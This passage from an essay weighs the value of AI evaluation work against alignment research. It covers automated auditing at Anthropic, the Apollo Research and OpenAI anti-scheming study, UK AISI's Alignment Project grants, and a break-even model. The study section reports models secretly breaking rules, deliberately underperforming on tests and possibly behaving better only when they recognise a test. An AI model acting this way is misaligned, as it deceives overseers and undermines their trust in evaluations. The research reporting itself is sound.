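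This is less of an endorsement of capability evaluations than it may seem, because the remark comes in a passage about detecting and reducing misalignment. None of the author's examples of valuable work involves testing whether a model can write malware or help to grow a virus. The tools are probably meant to measure a model's tendencies.

Automated auditing at Anthropic is a good example of such a tool. As Leike describes it, researchers give an AI agent a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on an illegal market or a model that faces shutdown. The agent tries to get the model under test to misbehave, and another model judges the transcript. Leike considers this measure of alignment very imperfect but the best available, and says it has helped his colleagues decide what to change in training. For Opus 4.5, they removed a data set they found was making the model suspect it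 was being tested. The finished model was less suspicious and better behaved.

Capability tests help alignment less directly, mainly by showing whether a well-behaved model could fake good behaviour, as Barnes has pointed out. Evaluators also build environments and supporting software that alignment researchers can reuse. Evaluators' skill at designing tests will matter more if AI agents take over the research whose results can be scored.

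Alignment research also helps evaluators. Leike's colleagues looked inside their models to estimate how much the models' suspicion that they were being tested was distorting the results. When interpretability makes evaluations more reliable, that benefit should count towards *a*, so counting only the help evaluators give alignment would bias the comparison towards evaluation.

### Training models not to scheme

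In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study in which evaluators helped test whether an alignment method works. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles against strategic deception and covert action before acting.

Scheming is hard to observe directly, so the researchers measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, using 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments in total. These were meant to differ greatly from the training tasks so that a model couldn't pass by remembering what it had practised.

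| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

Both rates fell by a factor of about 30. They did not reach zero, and the researchers found more misbehaviour when they deliberately searched for it.

The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers therefore varied the models' awareness of being tested, and found that raising it reduced covert actions and lowering it increased them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models learning to recognise tests rather than becoming more honest.

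Test awareness alone could explain the fall in o3's rate of covert action from 13% to 0.4% if o3 recognised about 97% of the tests. This assumes that o3 never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and that the training didn't change how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. 97% seems high, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down, so the study can't rule this out. If o3 recognised only half of the tests, and never acted covertly in those, its rate in the others would be 0.8%, still a large improvement on 13%.

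The study is good evidence that evaluators can make alignment research better. OpenAI could have trained its models against scheming without Apollo, but would have found it harder to tell whether the training had worked and why it might not have. The study measured what the models tended to do rather than what they were able to do, so it isn't evidence for capability evaluations in the strict sense.

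### The Alignment Project

UK AISI has also raised money for alignment research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with just over £15 million from a coalition that included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the Canadian government's institute. That was already more than the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to an estimate in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

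In February 2026 new partners brought the fund's total to £27 million, slightly less than the round figure of £30 million. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this. The total is therefore not all British government spending, and the announcement doesn't give the institute's own share.

The institute had more than 800 applicants from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of £450,000. The projects include work by economists at Yale and MIT on incentives for AI systems, and by physicists at Stanford on making the results of training more predictable. Few of these people would have been candidates for a job at METR, so the fund may have increased the supply of alignment researchers instead of moving existing ones around.

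Some of the money pays for work outside alignment in the narrow sense. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* gives two goals. One is to design systems that don't attempt dangerous actions. The other, which is closer to security, is to stop systems from carrying out such actions even when they try.

The fund may not continue in this form. In February, the UK government promised a second round in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August, the UK AI Security Institute said in *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, although it expected to offer other academic grants. The 41 shortlisted projects that received no funding suggest that a shortage of money, as well as people, was limiting alignment research outside the companies.

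### How much help would be enough

To see how far these effects could change the result, split *e* into two parts. Let d be the direct value of an evaluator's year, from better decisions about models, and h the value of the help it gives to alignment research. Evaluation as a whole breaks even when

h = p·a + (1 − p)·o − d.

Someone who could do either kind of work should stay in evaluation only if *h* is at least *a* − *d*. The table uses *a* = 2 and *p* = 0.25.

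| Direct value d | Value of other jobs o | Help needed for the field to break even | Help needed for staying to match switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 2.0 |

In the second row, companies seldom act on evaluations, and each evaluator has to provide help worth a tenth of an alignment researcher's year. For Apollo's 19 staff, that is about two researcher-years annually. Nobody has measured the value of the study with OpenAI, but it could plausibly have been worth that much if it kept a training team from spending a year or two on a method that only taught models to recognise tests.

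The Alignment Project can be compared with the table more directly. At £150,000 for a year of research, £27 million pays for 180 years. If a fifth of that research would not have happened without the institute, and a grant recipient's year is also worth 2 units, the gain is 72 units. Spread over 150 staff-years (50 technical staff for three years), that makes h 0.48, which is more than enough for the second row and almost enough for the fourth. If only a twentieth of the research was additional, h is 0.12 and the institute falls short in both rows. The result depends mainly on what OpenAI, Anthropic and the other partners would otherwise have done with their money.

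METR has the weakest claim to this kind of credit for its capability tests. Its 31 staff would need to provide help worth about three researcher-years annually. Causing one six-week delay like Anthropic's every two years would be enough, if half of the people the company reassigned worked on alignment. But no outside capability test is known to have caused such a delay, and supporters can't count the same delay in both d and h.

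None of these effects is close to the values in the last column, so they give someone who could do good alignment research little reason to stay in evaluation. They also depend mostly on tests of tendencies and on a grant fund. A critic can accept all of them and still want evaluators to shift time from testing capabilities to testing tendencies, which many evaluators could start doing without changing employers.
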